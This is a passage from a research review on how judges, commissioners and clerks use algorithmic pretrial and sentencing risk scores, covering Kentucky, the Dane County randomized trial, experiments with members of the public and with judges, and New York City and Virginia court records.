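The January 2017 rules that Albright describes had three main requirements. The case had to come from an ordinary new arrest, not from something such as a warrant for missing court. Every charge had to be on a list of nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance. The person needed a combined PSA score below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12, which appears to be the sum of the two six-point scores. About 21% of all cases met all three requirements, and the charge requirement excluded more cases than the score requirement did.

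Mr. Reed's scores of 4 and 3 would have added up to 7. If the police in Kentucky had arrested him for shoplifting instead of a felony, he could have gone home without a judge looking at his case. With one pending charge, his scores would have been 5 and 5, and a judge would have set his bail.

Only cases that score 8 or more go to a judge, who might notice a mistake in the record that raised the score. If a mistake lowers the score from 8 to 7, no judge sees the case.

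Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release* reports that in April 2020, during the pandemic, the Kentucky Supreme Court extended the program to all nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors and Class D felonies, the state's least serious felony class. A new Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol replaced it in January 2024. Pretrial specialists can still release people who meet the criteria without contacting a judge, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page.

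Christopher, Rowe and Sturtevant (2024), in *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*, counted how many cases in the district courts, the lower level of the state's trial courts, ended this way:

| Year ending June 30 | District court cases | Administrative releases | Share | People released this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 151,111 | 28,111 | 19% | 25,999 |
| 2024 | 84,741 | 14,628 | 17% | 13,836 |

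The number of releases nearly halved, but so did the total number of cases, and Christopher and colleagues do not explain why. The share of cases ending in release hardly changed, so these figures are not evidence that the new protocol was much stricter.

Albright estimated the program's effects by comparing eligible and ineligible cases in 99 counties before and after each county adopted it. Before the program, judges released about 20% of eligible people on recognizance. The program raised that share by 50 percentage points and cut the time eligible people spent in jail by about 42%, or 21 hours on average. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points from a base of 10.7%. The estimated increase in new arrests was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from no change.

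Albright estimates that the people released on recognizance only because of the program were about twice as likely to miss court as those whom judges would have released that way without it. So the judges had picked out a safer group in telephone decisions that took only a few minutes. Some of this could have come from the PSA scores they were given, because eligible people's combined scores could range from 2 to 7.

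One aim of the program was to save resources for higher-risk cases, but there is no direct evidence that judges spent more time on them. Albright studied bail, detention and misconduct, not the length of calls or how much judges read. She found no sign that judges became harsher in the remaining cases, where bail amounts stayed about the same, but judges may still have read those cases more closely.

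The extra time each remaining case could get is also small. If a judge handles 100 calls of 3 minutes each and the program removes 21 of them, that frees 63 minutes. Spread over the other 79 calls, that adds about 48 seconds to each. But the judge doesn't have to use the time that way, and a judge who takes the calls one by one may go back to other work instead.

### What different clerks do

Clerks do several different jobs in a court, and how they encounter risk scores depends on the job. Court clerks manage records and schedules. According to Darcy, Kentucky's court clerks send lists of upcoming cases to pretrial staff and receive the paperwork after a bail decision. She says the pretrial staff calculate the scores and pass them to the judge.

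A clerk-magistrate is a court official with some of a judge's powers, which in Massachusetts, for example, can include setting bail when the court is closed. A clerk-magistrate who sees a risk score when setting bail is in the position of a judge rather than a pretrial officer. Mapping Pretrial Injustice found three jurisdictions where the results went to a commissioner or magistrate, but did not say whether any of these officials was a clerk-magistrate.

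Law clerks and research attorneys help judges with summaries, legal research, analysis and drafting, according to a court spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). A law clerk who summarizes a file before sentencing could put a risk score in the first line or leave it out, and either choice might affect what the judge reads next.

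There is little research on how clerks use scores. Riley's findings about changed answers and overrides come from pretrial staff, who interview defendants and run the instrument, so the findings are not evidence that clerks do the same.

Two California courts are testing software that does some of a law clerk's work. In February 2026, about six civil judges in Los Angeles County got access to Learned Hand, which uses language models to summarize motions and draft tentative rulings. In Riverside County, civil and probate attorneys mainly use it to draft research memos for judges, according to CalMatters. The software does not produce risk scores. Both courts use it mainly in civil cases, though the Los Angeles contract also covers some criminal motions, such as requests to exclude evidence. One Los Angeles judge, who had not used the software, told the Los Angeles Times that a draft becomes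 a reference point even for a judge who rejects it. The same concern applies to risk scores. Neither news report cites any measurement of this effect. The court requires judges to review and edit each draft, which only partly answers the objection because they would still start from the software's conclusion. Asking them to write down a provisional ruling before they open the draft would address it more directly.

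## What randomized experiments found

Interviews can reveal how judges use risk scores, but showing what they would have decided without one takes an experiment, in which chance determines which cases come with a score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomized test of an algorithmic risk score in a working court. Decades earlier, experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines. Other researchers have shown scores to members of the public, or to judges deciding invented cases. Most of these studies measure decisions or predictions, so they offer little evidence about how long participants spent reading.

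### How the Dane County trial worked

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and covered people who were still in jail at their first appearance. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence. For even-numbered cases, county staff printed the person's PSA scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, and gave copies to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer. For odd-numbered cases, the software blocked printing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the clerk usually read the number aloud when calling the case, so anyone in the room could notice a missing printout. The two groups were very similar in race, sex, age, charges and PSA scores.

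With or without the printout, the commissioner had the charges and a sworn police account, could search state court records, and heard from both lawyers, whose offices usually made some effort to prepare. Judges in many bail courts have less information, so a score might influence them more.

### Effects on decisions

Among people with a rearrest score of 5, the printout lowered the share of signature bonds by 13 percentage points, and small cash bail replaced most of the lost bonds. Danser and colleagues report that bail was $500 or less in 19% of these cases without the printout and 30% with it, while the share with higher bail hardly changed (23% and 25%).

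Two analyses of the trial's first year appear to contradict this result, because they found almost no overall difference in signature bonds.

| Analysis | Hearings | Signature bonds with printout | Signature bonds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greiner and colleagues | 2,262 from the first year | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* | 1,891 from the first year, one per person | 74.4% | 74.8% |
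| Danser and colleagues | Full trial, rearrest score of 5 only | 45% | 58% |

The results are compatible because the printout had opposite effects on different people, and these largely cancel out in the overall average. Greiner and colleagues found that the printout led to more signature bonds for people with low rearrest scores and fewer for people with scores of 4, 5 or 6.

Measuring agreement with the recommendation avoids this problem because it counts changes in either direction that follow the recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1.7 to 9.5 points. If 28 people in every 1,000 moved from cash bail to a signature bond as recommended, and another 28 moved the other way, also as recommended, agreement would rise by 5.6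 points but the overall share of signature bonds would not change. Even with the printout, the commissioner's decision often differed from the recommendation, and in those cases the recommendation was usually harsher.

The 13-point gap is real but not typical. Danser and colleagues present it as an example, and high scores were much less common than low ones. They describe the changes in decisions across the whole trial as modest.

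Imai and colleagues also found some evidence that the printout affected men and women differently. The share of women who received signature bonds was 84% with the printout and 79% without it, while for men it was 72% and 74%. The researchers call this only suggestive, and the sample included just 400 women.

Greiner and colleagues report that the variance of bail amounts, a measure of their spread, was about half as large with the printout. More uniform bail could mean that the commissioner was less swayed by mood or fatigue, or that he paid less attention to differences between people. But the result is fragile, because variance depends heavily on extreme values and the largest bail in the data was $1 million. If that case fell in the half without printouts, it alone would account for about half of the difference in variance.

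### What came with the score

The trial tested a whole printout, so the score may not have caused all of these changes. The printout also contained a better criminal history than the commissioner would otherwise have seen. The staff who prepared it searched state, federal and out-of-state records, and the district attorney's office admitted that its own searches were sometimes less complete. The commissioner who heard most of the cases said that prosecutors did not always know whether a person had another case pending.

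A commissioner might set cash bail because a man's printout lists a pending case that nobody in the room had known about. In the trial, this would count as an effect of the PSA, even though the commissioner weighed a relevant fact and might have ignored the score.

The results for the violence flag suggest that the criminal history on the printout influenced the commissioner's decisions. Among people with a flag, the share who received signature bonds was 15 percentage points lower when the printout was available, yet the commissioner said he paid the flag little attention. Greiner and colleagues suggest that he may have reacted to flagged people's criminal records, which tend to be long and were easier to see on the printout. A trial with a third group of cases, in which the commissioner received the criminal history without scores or a recommendation, could have separated the effect of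 the history from that of the scores and recommendation.

The printout could also influence the commissioner's decision through the lawyers. He often asked them to refer to it or to explain why their request differed from its recommendation. He ordinarily ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one. If a low score led the prosecutor to agree, the commissioner could therefore order the bond without thinking much about the case. This effect was probably limited, because the lawyers usually received the printout only minutes before the session.

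Pretrial staff relied on the recommendations more completely than anyone else in the trial. Commissioners decided whether to place a released person under supervision but rarely chose the level. In the half of cases without printouts, staff chose the level using their own judgment. In the half with printouts, staff applied the recommended level almost automatically, while the change researchers measured in bail decisions was modest.

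### The same commissioner in both halves

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of the cases, so a stricter judge in one half cannot explain the difference between the two. But this also means that the trial mostly measured how one person responded to the PSA.

Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, then at whether the person had a pending case, and then at the rearrest score. He gave less weight to the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence. He called the PSA "the best tool I have" and said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail. The final results showed no such effect.

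As Hanson became familiar with the PSA, he also felt better able to guess what the missing printouts would have shown. If he guessed correctly in a quarter of the hearings without a printout and acted on the guess, a true effect of 8 points would appear as 6.

Commissioners could guess a missing score more easily when a defendant returned. The trial assigned hearings, rather than people, to include a printout or not, so someone arrested twice could appear once with a printout and once without. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) reports that 968 of the 4,445 people in an extended version of the data had at least two cases. Imai and colleagues and Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first case. This removes the problem of a commissioner remembering someone's earlier printout, but not the effect of what he had learned about the PSA in general. It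 also leaves out all the later cases of people who were arrested again.

The trial may also understate the effect of providing scores in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations when she sees them in a larger share of cases. In a separate model, a judge with limited capacity responds less if the instrument rates many people as high risk. These are assumptions in a simulation based on the Dane County data, not measurements of the commissioner's behavior, but they are plausible reasons why a trial that provides scores in half of cases might not predict the effect of full adoption.

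### What the trial can say about reading

Greiner and colleagues watched five sessions and found that a hearing typically lasted 3 to 7 minutes, with 20 to 40 people appearing in 90 to 150 minutes. They did not compare hearings with and without printouts. Their data cover bail, charges, jail stays, arrests, missed court dates and the PSA's inputs and outputs, but not how long hearings lasted or how long the commissioner spent preparing. Danser and colleagues' final summary reports neither measure.

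Hearings could easily have become longer with a PSA printout, because the commissioner normally mentioned the PSA when announcing a decision, and a staff member often brought it up if nobody else had. Preparation could have become shorter at the same time.

The best evidence on preparation comes from three sessions in which a researcher sat beside the commissioner. In most cases he had read the charges and the police account before the hearing, then quickly reviewed them with the printout, if there was one. This is a good sign for independent assessment, though he knew he was being watched. It also means he often had a first impression before he saw the score, which should weaken anchoring and make it possible for the score to prompt him to reconsider that impression.

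The small average effect on decisions does not fill this gap. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* includes a simple model that helps to explain why. With probability J, the judge accepts the recommendation outright. Otherwise she decides for herself and may happen to agree with it anyway. If she would agree in a share *a* of cases without seeing the recommendation, then

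rise in agreement = J × (1 − a).

In Dane County, the rise was 5.6 points. If the commissioner would have matched 67% of recommendations without seeing them, J is about 17%, or anywhere from roughly 5% to 29% given the margin of error on the 5.6 points. The result is compatible with a commissioner who accepted the recommendation without further thought in one hearing out of six, because he would have reached the same decision anyway in two-thirds of those hearings. It is equally compatible with a commissioner who read everything each time and changed his mind in about 6 hearings out of 100.

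A trial that compares cases with and without a printout cannot detect a change that affects both. Suppose Hanson used to spend 3 minutes preparing for each case and cut this to 2 after the county introduced the PSA in April 2017, because he had learned which facts to look for. He would spend 2 minutes with or without a printout, so the trial would find no effect even if it measured his time perfectly. Detecting the change would require timings from before that date or from a similar court without the PSA.

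### No change in arrests or missed court dates

Danser and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the printouts on missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. There was a new arrest in 28% of cases with printouts and 27% of cases without them.

The researchers offer two explanations, neither of which they consider certain. The PSA may have done a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and the type of bail may rarely have changed how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail. In the first-year figures, the printout changed a net 56 decisions per 1,000. If 5% of those 56 people behaved differently as a result, that would be about 3 people, and the net effect would be smaller because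 some of the changes were toward leniency.

The unchanged arrest rate is therefore not evidence that the commissioner kept assessing cases independently. It might have stayed the same even if he had read half as much.

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked more closely at whether the printout made decisions more accurate. They count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then fails, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But the lottery gives both halves about the same share of people who would fail on a signature bond, which makes it possible to calculate the difference in mistakes:

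change in mistakes = change in cash bail rate + 2 × change in rate of failed signature bonds.

The formula counts each failed bond twice. An extra failed bond is itself a mistake, and if the number of cash bails stays the same, it also implies that one more cash bail went to somebody who would have behaved. In Imai and colleagues' data, the formula gives just under 2 fewer mistakes per 100 hearings for new arrests and just under 1 more for missed court dates. Chance alone could easily produce differences of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues also find no significant improvement.

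Their method assumes that the printout affects a person's behavior only through the bail decision. The different supervision levels make that assumption somewhat less plausible, since closer supervision might itself prevent a missed court date.

The researchers also estimate that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have produced worse decisions than the commissioner made, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it. The commissioner may have known things about the defendants that the PSA did not include, or the county may simply have designed a harsh framework. A commissioner who granted more signature bonds without reading the case files would also have made fewer mistakes of that kind.

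### A second trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomized trial of the PSA, in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties in Utah. Judges made their decisions in an online system. They had the charges, a police affidavit and, in cases assigned to receive it, the PSA. They could also search for the person's criminal history online.

This design avoids one weakness of the Dane County trial, because the judges decided from the file and lawyers could not mention the score to them in argument. The researchers also obtained the materials that the judges saw, so they could check whether a fact in the police affidavit, such as a threat to the victim, affected decisions less when the judge also had a score. Finding this would be much better evidence that scores reduce independent assessment than finding a change in the number of people released.

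The optional search is also a useful measure of judges' own research, because a judge who stops looking up criminal histories once the PSA is available is doing less of it, although she may reasonably think the PSA already covers them. The online system might also have kept an access log, which would help to measure reading time. The trial's primary outcomes were new arrests, new violent arrests and missed court dates, as in Dane County.

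### Experiments with members of the public

Researchers can recruit hundreds of ordinary people online far more easily than they can recruit judges. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people to predict how likely 25 real defendants were to miss court or be arrested if released. Everyone read short profiles giving each defendant's age, race, sex, offense, and previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the outcomes and could pay participants more for accurate predictions.

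Green and Chen measured the score's influence on predictions about each defendant as

influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where t is the average prediction from people who saw the score, c is the average from people who did not, and r is the score's own prediction. If people without the score put a man's risk at 40%, the score gives 20% and people who see it say 30%, the influence is one half. A result of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

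People who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score did. They could have earned more by copying it, so they were not accepting it automatically. But they were bad at deciding when to disagree with it. Those who felt more confident tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

The defendant's race also affected how people used the score. When the score was higher than the risk they would otherwise have predicted, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. They were also 36.4% more likely to predict a risk above the score for Black defendants than for white ones.

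The experiment provides little evidence about whether a score stops people from noticing other relevant facts, because the profiles contained almost none. Apart from race and sex, participants saw only the facts that the score already used, and nothing like a doctor's letter explaining a missed court date. They could therefore use information that the score left out mainly by reacting to the defendant's race or sex, which is not what people mean when they defend a judge's independence.

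A score can also change how much people care about risk. Green's review of oversight policies described this effect in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Government Technology's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* reports researchers' concern that judges might change their priorities in the same way without realizing it. To detect this effect, researchers have to ask people for both a prediction and a decision. If two groups put a defendant's risk at 40% but the group with the score detains him more often, the score has changed the weight that group gives to risk rather than its estimate of the risk. Dane County's data can't separate the two effects because nobody recorded the commissioner's own estimate of each person's risk.

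### Experiments with judges

Judges have training, experience and habits that online participants lack, so results from the public may not apply to them. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 American judges invented cases to sentence. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judge received a risk assessment.

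According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, the risk assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate affluent defendants but led to more severe sentences for poor defendants.

An average could again hide the effect. If judges without the assessment jailed 50% of both poor and affluent defendants, and judges with it jailed 60% of poor defendants and 40% of affluent ones, the overall rate would stay at 50% as long as the two groups were the same size.

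These judges responded to the score differently depending on who the defendant was, so they were not simply following it. By the definition used for independent assessment, this suggests they were still weighing other facts, but few people would call those facts a good reason for a different sentence. One possible explanation is that judges normally treat poverty as a partial excuse for a crime, and a risk assessment leads them to see it instead as a sign that the defendant may reoffend.

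Similar experiments have looked at decisions about young people. *What Are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* tested 170 judges' recommendations for a high-risk and a low-risk adolescent, with and without a rating from a risk instrument. This design can show whether judges distinguish the two adolescents using only the facts of the case. If they do, their agreement with the rating is weak evidence that they relied on it. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, in *What’s Risk Got to Do With It*, examined how judges and probation officers turn a label such as "high risk" into a probability, and whether that probability explains their decisions to confine a young person. A judge may follow the label and still misunderstand the evidence, for example by thinking "high risk" means an 80% chance of a new offense when the true figure is 40%.

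Invented cases let researchers control what each judge sees, but they remove much of what might push a judge toward a shortcut. The judge has no crowded courtroom waiting, no lawyer objecting and no risk of appearing in the newspaper if a released person commits a crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly say that experiments comparing people with algorithms simplify the information real judges deal with. A judge who reads a one-page case carefully at her desk may not read a police report carefully when 30 people are waiting.

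### Time limits and response times

Testing whether rushed judges depend more on scores requires an experiment that varies both the score and the time available. The Dane County trial varied only whether the judge received the printout. Green and Chen varied only whether people saw the score, and Skeem and colleagues varied the score and the defendant's wealth. None of these experiments can show whether a score that has little effect on an unhurried judge has a larger effect on a rushed one.

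Green and Chen report how long people took, but only for both groups combined. The median participant finished the whole task in 12 minutes, which is less than 30 seconds per defendant even if the instructions and surveys took no time. Comparing the two groups' times would show whether people read the profiles faster when they had a score. It would not show how judges behave, because people paid by the task have a reason to hurry.

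Researchers could test for anchoring more easily by giving half of the judges the score before the case file and the other half the score after it.

The main obstacle to studying time pressure in judges is the number of decisions required. To test whether haste increases a score's effect, researchers have to compare its effect on rushed judges with its effect on unhurried ones. That takes about four times as many decisions as measuring a single effect of the same size. With 340 judges split evenly among four groups and making one yes-or-no decision each, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects, researchers would need roughly 3,100 decisions, or about 160 judges deciding 20 short cases each.

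## What court records show about following and departing from scores

The Dane County trial covered a few thousand hearings, most of them before one commissioner, while court records cover hundreds of thousands of routine decisions by many judges. These records usually include the risk level, the charge and the decision, which is enough to test whether judges simply follow the recommendation. If they did, everyone with the same recommendation would get the same decision, regardless of facts outside the score.

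Court records don't show how long a judge looked at the file. When two people with the same score get different decisions, something other than the score may have influenced the judge, but it could be a detail deep in the police report or just the charge at the top of the page.

### The same score in New York City

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examines 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's Release Assessment predicts only whether a person will come back to court. Scores run from 0 to 25, and unlike on the PSA, a higher score means a better chance of returning. Staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency interview people before the arraignment and give the results to the judge and both lawyers. The assessment recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people and recommended against it for 9%. For the few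 in between, it recommended considering all options.

| Most serious charge | Judge followed a recommendation to release | Judge followed a recommendation against release | Released with a perfect score of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% | 39% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% | 71% |
| Misdemeanor | 83% | 75% | 95% |

"Release" in the table means release on recognizance. People whom judges put under supervision instead also went home, but with conditions.

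The last column is the best test of whether judges copied the assessment, because everyone in it has the same score and recommendation. Judges released 95% of these people when the charge was a misdemeanor and 39% when it was a violent felony, so they were not copying the assessment.

The city's judges may still have been using a very simple rule. In cases with a release recommendation, a judge who looked only at the severity of the charge, releasing everyone accused of a misdemeanor and nobody accused of a violent felony, would match 83% of the actual misdemeanor decisions and 70% of the violent felony decisions. Weapons cases fit such a rule even better. Judges followed the recommendation to release in 48% of violent felony cases involving assault but only 11% of those involving firearms or other weapons, so a judge who refused release in every weapons case without reading the file would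 match 89% of the decisions.

Goh and colleagues think judges need training, because people charged with violent felonies in New York are more likely than others to return to court. Training would help if judges were trying to predict court attendance and getting it wrong. New York law doesn't allow judges to set bail because a person seems dangerous, but it does require them to consider any history of using or possessing a gun and whether the current case involves serious harm. Some judges may also worry that the person will commit a new crime, whatever the statute permits, and better information about court attendance would not change their minds.

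The high agreement in misdemeanor cases is also hard to attribute to the assessment. New York's bail reform abolished bail for most misdemeanors (Picard, Rodriguez and Rempel, 2022, *Moving Past Arbitrary Bail*), so judges often had few options besides recognizance and supervision. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether judges looked at the assessment.

Judges may depart from some recommendations because they count the same fact twice. They were less likely to follow a release recommendation for people with previous warrants, recent convictions or no current address, although the score already includes these facts. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give these facts too much weight. Part of the pattern has another explanation, which is that the recommendation covers everyone who scores from 19 to 25, and people with previous warrants tend to be nearer 19. A judge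 who paid attention to the exact score would therefore release fewer people with warrants without counting anything twice.

The judges' reaction to the exact score looks too strong. In the agency's own validation study, 96% of released people with a score of 25 attended every court date, compared with 93% of those with a 23 or 24. In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges released 39% of people with a 25 and 29% of those with a 23 or 24. A 3-percentage-point difference in attendance hardly explains a 10-point difference in release, unless the judges were reacting to something else that differed between the groups. Comparing people with and without warrants who had the same exact score would give a clearer answer.

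Judges' decisions also varied with the defendant's race and the borough, neither of which should matter. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the assessment recommended for release, judges released 43% of white, 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black defendants. Adjusting for the charge, criminal record, housing and other differences reduced the gap between white and Black defendants from 17 percentage points to 9. In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed 39% to 43%. Prosecutors' differing policies may explain some of the difference between boroughs.

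When judges respond to facts outside the score, that is a sign of independent assessment only if those facts should affect the decision. The judges also responded quickly. Picard and colleagues describe arraignments in which the prosecutor speaks, the defense lawyer answers and the judge decides, often all within minutes.

### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

The New York figures measure agreement with the assessment, not reliance on it, because nobody knows what the same judges would have decided without it. Kentucky's records allow a comparison over time. A 2011 law there made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision and required judges to release people with low or moderate risk without payment unless they gave a reason not to.

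Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the change using data on more than one million criminal cases. Her article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* reports a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also increased.

In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

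The effect on releases from jail was even smaller. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* gives the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants as 63% before the change and 67% after it. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, the rate would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of 4. One likely reason is that many defendants can pay their bail. A judge who drops a $500 bail that a defendant would have paid has made a different decision without changing whether the defendant is released.

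According to an American Constitution Society brief, the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so departed from the default of release without money bail in almost two-thirds of these cases. Some judges follow the recommendations most of the time, while others rarely do.

The fading effect is evidence against the worry that judges defer more to a score the longer they work with it. But habit may not fully explain the fading. In 2013, Kentucky replaced its risk instrument and began to phase in Administrative Release. Both changes came between the new law and 2016, so either could have affected the trend.

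Judges who returned to their old habits were not necessarily reading cases more carefully. Kentucky's judges decided bail in a few minutes by telephone both before and after the law. If a judge had habitually set money bail for certain charges, going back to that habit meant she relied less on the score but did not assess the person any more fully.

### The recommendation without the score

A new score usually comes with a new recommendation, so most studies cannot separate their effects on judges' decisions. Kentucky is an exception because its judges already had the risk levels before June 2011, and the law that took effect that month added only the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses this change to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

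Kentucky's instrument at the time added up points for the person's record, current charge and circumstances. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Pretrial officers told the judge the level but not the points. Under the new law, low- and moderate-risk cases came with a recommendation against money bail, while high-risk cases still came with no recommendation.

Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, a period in which the instrument itself stayed the same. Her first method compares the change in the two groups:

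effect = (change for low and moderate risk) − (change for high risk).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all defendants, such as a general increase in leniency after the law passed. The recommendation raised the share of cases without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50%.

The high-risk group may be a poor comparison, because people with 20 points differ greatly from people with 3. Albright's second method therefore uses only cases near the cutoff. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 are nearly alike, but the judge hears "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. That label could affect the decision even without a recommendation, so she subtracted the jump at the cutoff before the law from the jump afterward. The effect was again about 50%.

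The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is reassuring. The main gap in the evidence is that the data cover less than three months before the law, which makes it hard to be sure that the groups were following the same trend. The data also end in mid-2013, so they can't show how long the effect lasted.

Why would judges change their decisions when they had learned nothing new about the defendant? Albright's answer is that the recommendation made mistakes cheaper. In her model, the judge pays a price in reputation when somebody she released without money bail gets into trouble. Let *p* be the chance of that and *F* the price. Money bail has its own cost, because with probability *q* the person cannot pay and stays in jail, at a cost of *C*. The judge chooses release without money bail if

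p × F ≤ q × C.

Suppose money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, *C* is 1 and *F* is 4. The judge then releases people without money bail up to a risk of 12.5%. If the recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature and *F* falls to 2, the limit rises to 25%. She would now release a defendant with a 20% risk without money bail, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

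Albright argues that a lenient recommendation makes release less risky for the judge, the reverse of the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where a recommendation to jail makes release riskier. As evidence, Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

Albright's results fit this theory, but they also fit others. The recommendation came from a statute, and judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature should decide how much risk the public bears. They may also have wanted to avoid giving a reason for departing from it, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The study does rule out fairly well that judges had simply learned something from the score, since the risk levels had not changed.

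The recommendation had a smaller effect for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who served areas with more Black defendants responded less to it. A uniform rule therefore widened the racial gap in bail among people the instrument rated the same.

Albright's data don't record what the officer and the judge discussed on the telephone, so these findings don't show that judges began to listen less carefully. A judge might have heard every detail and then followed the recommendation for protection from blame, or might have stopped the officer after hearing "low risk."

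### What a departure rate depends on

The Kentucky figures also show why the number of departures is a poor measure of independence. Before the recommendations, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail. Under the legislature's cutoff of 14 points, 90% of cases received a recommendation for such release. Judges who kept deciding cases exactly as before would have departed from most of those recommendations without any new effort.

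Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice. With that cutoff, the judges would have seemed to follow the scores much more often without changing any decisions. Officials can therefore raise or lower the departure rate by changing the cutoff.

The cutoff also affects the direction of departures. In New York City, where the assessment recommended release for nearly everyone, judges mostly departed by being stricter. In another large city, which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk people but 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk people, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). If judges feared blame, we would expect them to rarely release people against a recommendation to detain, but these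 judges did so more than half the time. They may have been unusually willing to risk blame, or the algorithm's designers may have set the cutoff for detention at a lower level of risk than local judges would.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Besides risk, a sentencing judge has to consider other things, such as how much punishment the person deserves. Virginia's records show how these considerations can conflict with a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened after the state adopted risk assessment for felony sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). According to the Washington Informer, the state introduced the algorithm in 2002, and the study covers tens of thousands of felony convictions between 2000 and 2004.

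Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this led to fewer new crimes. They also report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges departed from the scores most clearly when defendants were young. Risk instruments give young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges were systematically lenient toward them, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and the judges seem to have agreed.

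Even so, the Washington Informer reports that people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after the change, with sentences 12% longer relative to older people. This can happen even when judges are lenient, because a judge can discount a score and still be influenced by it. If a young man's score would add a year to his sentence and the judge adds three months, she has departed from the score, but he serves three months more than he would have without it. A study that counted only departures would treat this case as resistance to the score.

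Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize other factors associated with departures. Employed and married people got more lenient sentences than the algorithm recommended, and Black defendants got longer ones. Having a job or a spouse may be a legitimate reason for leniency, since prison could do more damage in those cases. Race is never a legitimate reason, and they suggest that bias may explain the longer sentences for Black defendants.

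In the 2024 published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac interpret the systematic departures as a sign that judges had aims other than the one the algorithm was designed for. This seems right for departures based on age. A judge who is lenient toward a 19-year-old may accept the prediction that he is likely to reoffend but reject what it implies for his sentence. She is then making an independent judgment about punishment, though she needs only his date of birth from the file to make it.

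Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations in every case. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, the simulation produced shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. It assumes that people who went to prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people partly because of real warning signs in the file, the simulation underestimates reoffending under this policy.

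### Judges who depart well and judges who depart badly

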